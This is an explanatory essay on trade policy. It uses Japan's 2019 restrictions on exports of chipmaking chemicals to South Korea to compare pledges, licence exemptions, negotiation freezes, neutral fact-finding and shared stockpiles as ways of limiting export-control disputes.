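Japan's trade ministry (METI) had begun approving EUV photoresist exports by November 2019, long before any panel could have ruled. A ruling would have helped most with hydrogen fluoride, but Korean buyers had largely replaced Japanese supplies within months. If South Korea had won, the ruling would by then have been useful mainly as a precedent for the next dispute.

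### Promises not to restrict exports

The simplest stronger design is a promise not to restrict or tax exports to partners. The United States and Japan made a limited promise of this kind in March 2023, when they agreed not to impose export duties on five battery minerals, including lithium and cobalt. They did this partly so that Japanese companies could benefit from American subsidies for electric cars.

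Similar wording for chip materials would not have stopped Japan in July 2019, because METI imposed licensing requirements, not duties. To apply to Japan's measures, a promise would also have to cover licences and delays. For example, it could treat an application from a known buyer as approved if officials had not refused it within 30 days. Japan would then have had to license the liquid hydrogen fluoride by early August or openly refuse.

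The main objection to such agreements is that governments need control over goods with military uses. Few governments would sign one without a security exception, but a broad exception would make its promises easy to evade. The American political process is another obstacle. In 2023, two senior Democrats in Congress, Richard Neal and Ron Wyden, objected that the administration had made the minerals agreement without congressional approval.

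### Standing licence exemptions for partners

A supplier can also exempt its partners from individual licences in advance. The US Commerce Department has done this since 2011 through the Strategic Trade Authorization exemption, which lets exporters send many controlled goods to about three dozen friendly countries. Japan and South Korea qualify in full, while Taiwan qualifies for a narrower version.

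Japan's trusted list offers a similar exemption, but Japan removed South Korea from it in 2019. An exemption is reassuring only if the supplier cannot withdraw it quickly. If the two countries had promised each other 180 days' notice, a change announced on 1 July 2019 would have taken effect on 28 December, eight days after METI eased licensing for some photoresist. The talks that led to that easing could have taken place without any interruption of supplies.

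The objection to exemptions is that they make leaks easier, and METI could point to the hydrogen fluoride that had reached China without its permission. A supplier bound by 180 days' notice would want the power to stop a particular buyer or shipment at once. It could keep that power even if it could not move a whole country to individual licences without notice.

### A freeze during talks

The standstill agreement that the Trump administration suggested in 2019 would have prevented the removal of South Korea's trusted status, but the suggestion came almost four weeks after the licence rule took effect. A better agreement would start the standstill automatically when a partner asks for consultations. South Korea could then have suspended the rule by asking for them on 1 July, before exporters needed any new licences.

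But a freeze also gives buyers time to stockpile. That is harmless, even helpful, when Korean factories are building up a reserve of photoresist, but it is a serious problem when a government wants to stop goods from being passed on to China. Chinese factories stocked up on equipment before the 2023 controls took effect. A short freeze of perhaps 30 days would limit stockpiling but leave less time to settle the dispute.

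Governments could also misuse an automatic freeze by requesting talks whenever a partner announced a control they disliked. A freeze would therefore suit restrictions aimed at another partner better than joint controls on China.

### Neutral fact-finding

On 12 July 2019, South Korea proposed that a United Nations panel of experts or another international body investigate both countries' export controls. South Korea said it would apologise and correct the problem if the investigators found it at fault, and that otherwise Japan should apologise and withdraw its restrictions. Japan did not take up the offer.

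An investigator with access to both countries' licence records could have tested the weakest part of Japan's case, the undisclosed "inappropriate incidents". The investigator might have established within weeks that hydrogen fluoride had gone to China without Japanese permission, and whether anything similar had happened with photoresist or polyimide. A finding limited to one chemical would have made it harder for METI to justify restrictions on all three.

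The main objection to an outside investigation is secrecy, which METI raised in 2019. Evidence of illegal exports may come from intelligence or companies' confidential records, which the IPEF agreement explicitly lets members withhold. An investigator who reported only to the two governments would have reduced this problem, but Japan would still have had to trust someone outside its own ministry. South Korea's demand for an apology also made the proposal harder to accept, since an investigation would have ended in a public defeat for one side.

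### Shared stocks and swaps

Unlike the other designs, stockpiles can work even if the supplier breaks its promises. 早川 proposes joint stockpiles of critical minerals, along with emergency sharing and regular talks on export controls for semiconductors. When Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in July 2019, stockpiles inside South Korea would have worked from the first day, because Japan could not have withheld chemicals that were already there.

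South Korea bought roughly 100 tons of Japanese hydrogen fluoride a day in 2018, so a four-month stock would have been about 12,000 tons. Hydrogen fluoride is dangerous to store, and a leak at a plant in the Korean city of Gumi killed five people in 2012. Photoresist takes up much less space, but it deteriorates within months, so factories would have to keep using and replacing the stock.

Swaps avoid some of these costs because each side keeps its own supplies and lends them in an emergency. In March 2026, the Japanese energy company JERA and Korea Gas Corporation agreed on a framework for swapping liquefied natural gas. Swaps make sense for gas because both countries import it and a disruption elsewhere may affect one more than the other.

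The same idea fails for photoresist if Japan withholds it. South Korea would need a swap with another buyer, and the obvious candidate is Taiwan. But TSMC relies on the same Japanese resist makers and competes with Samsung, so it would have to lend a rival resist that it might soon need itself.
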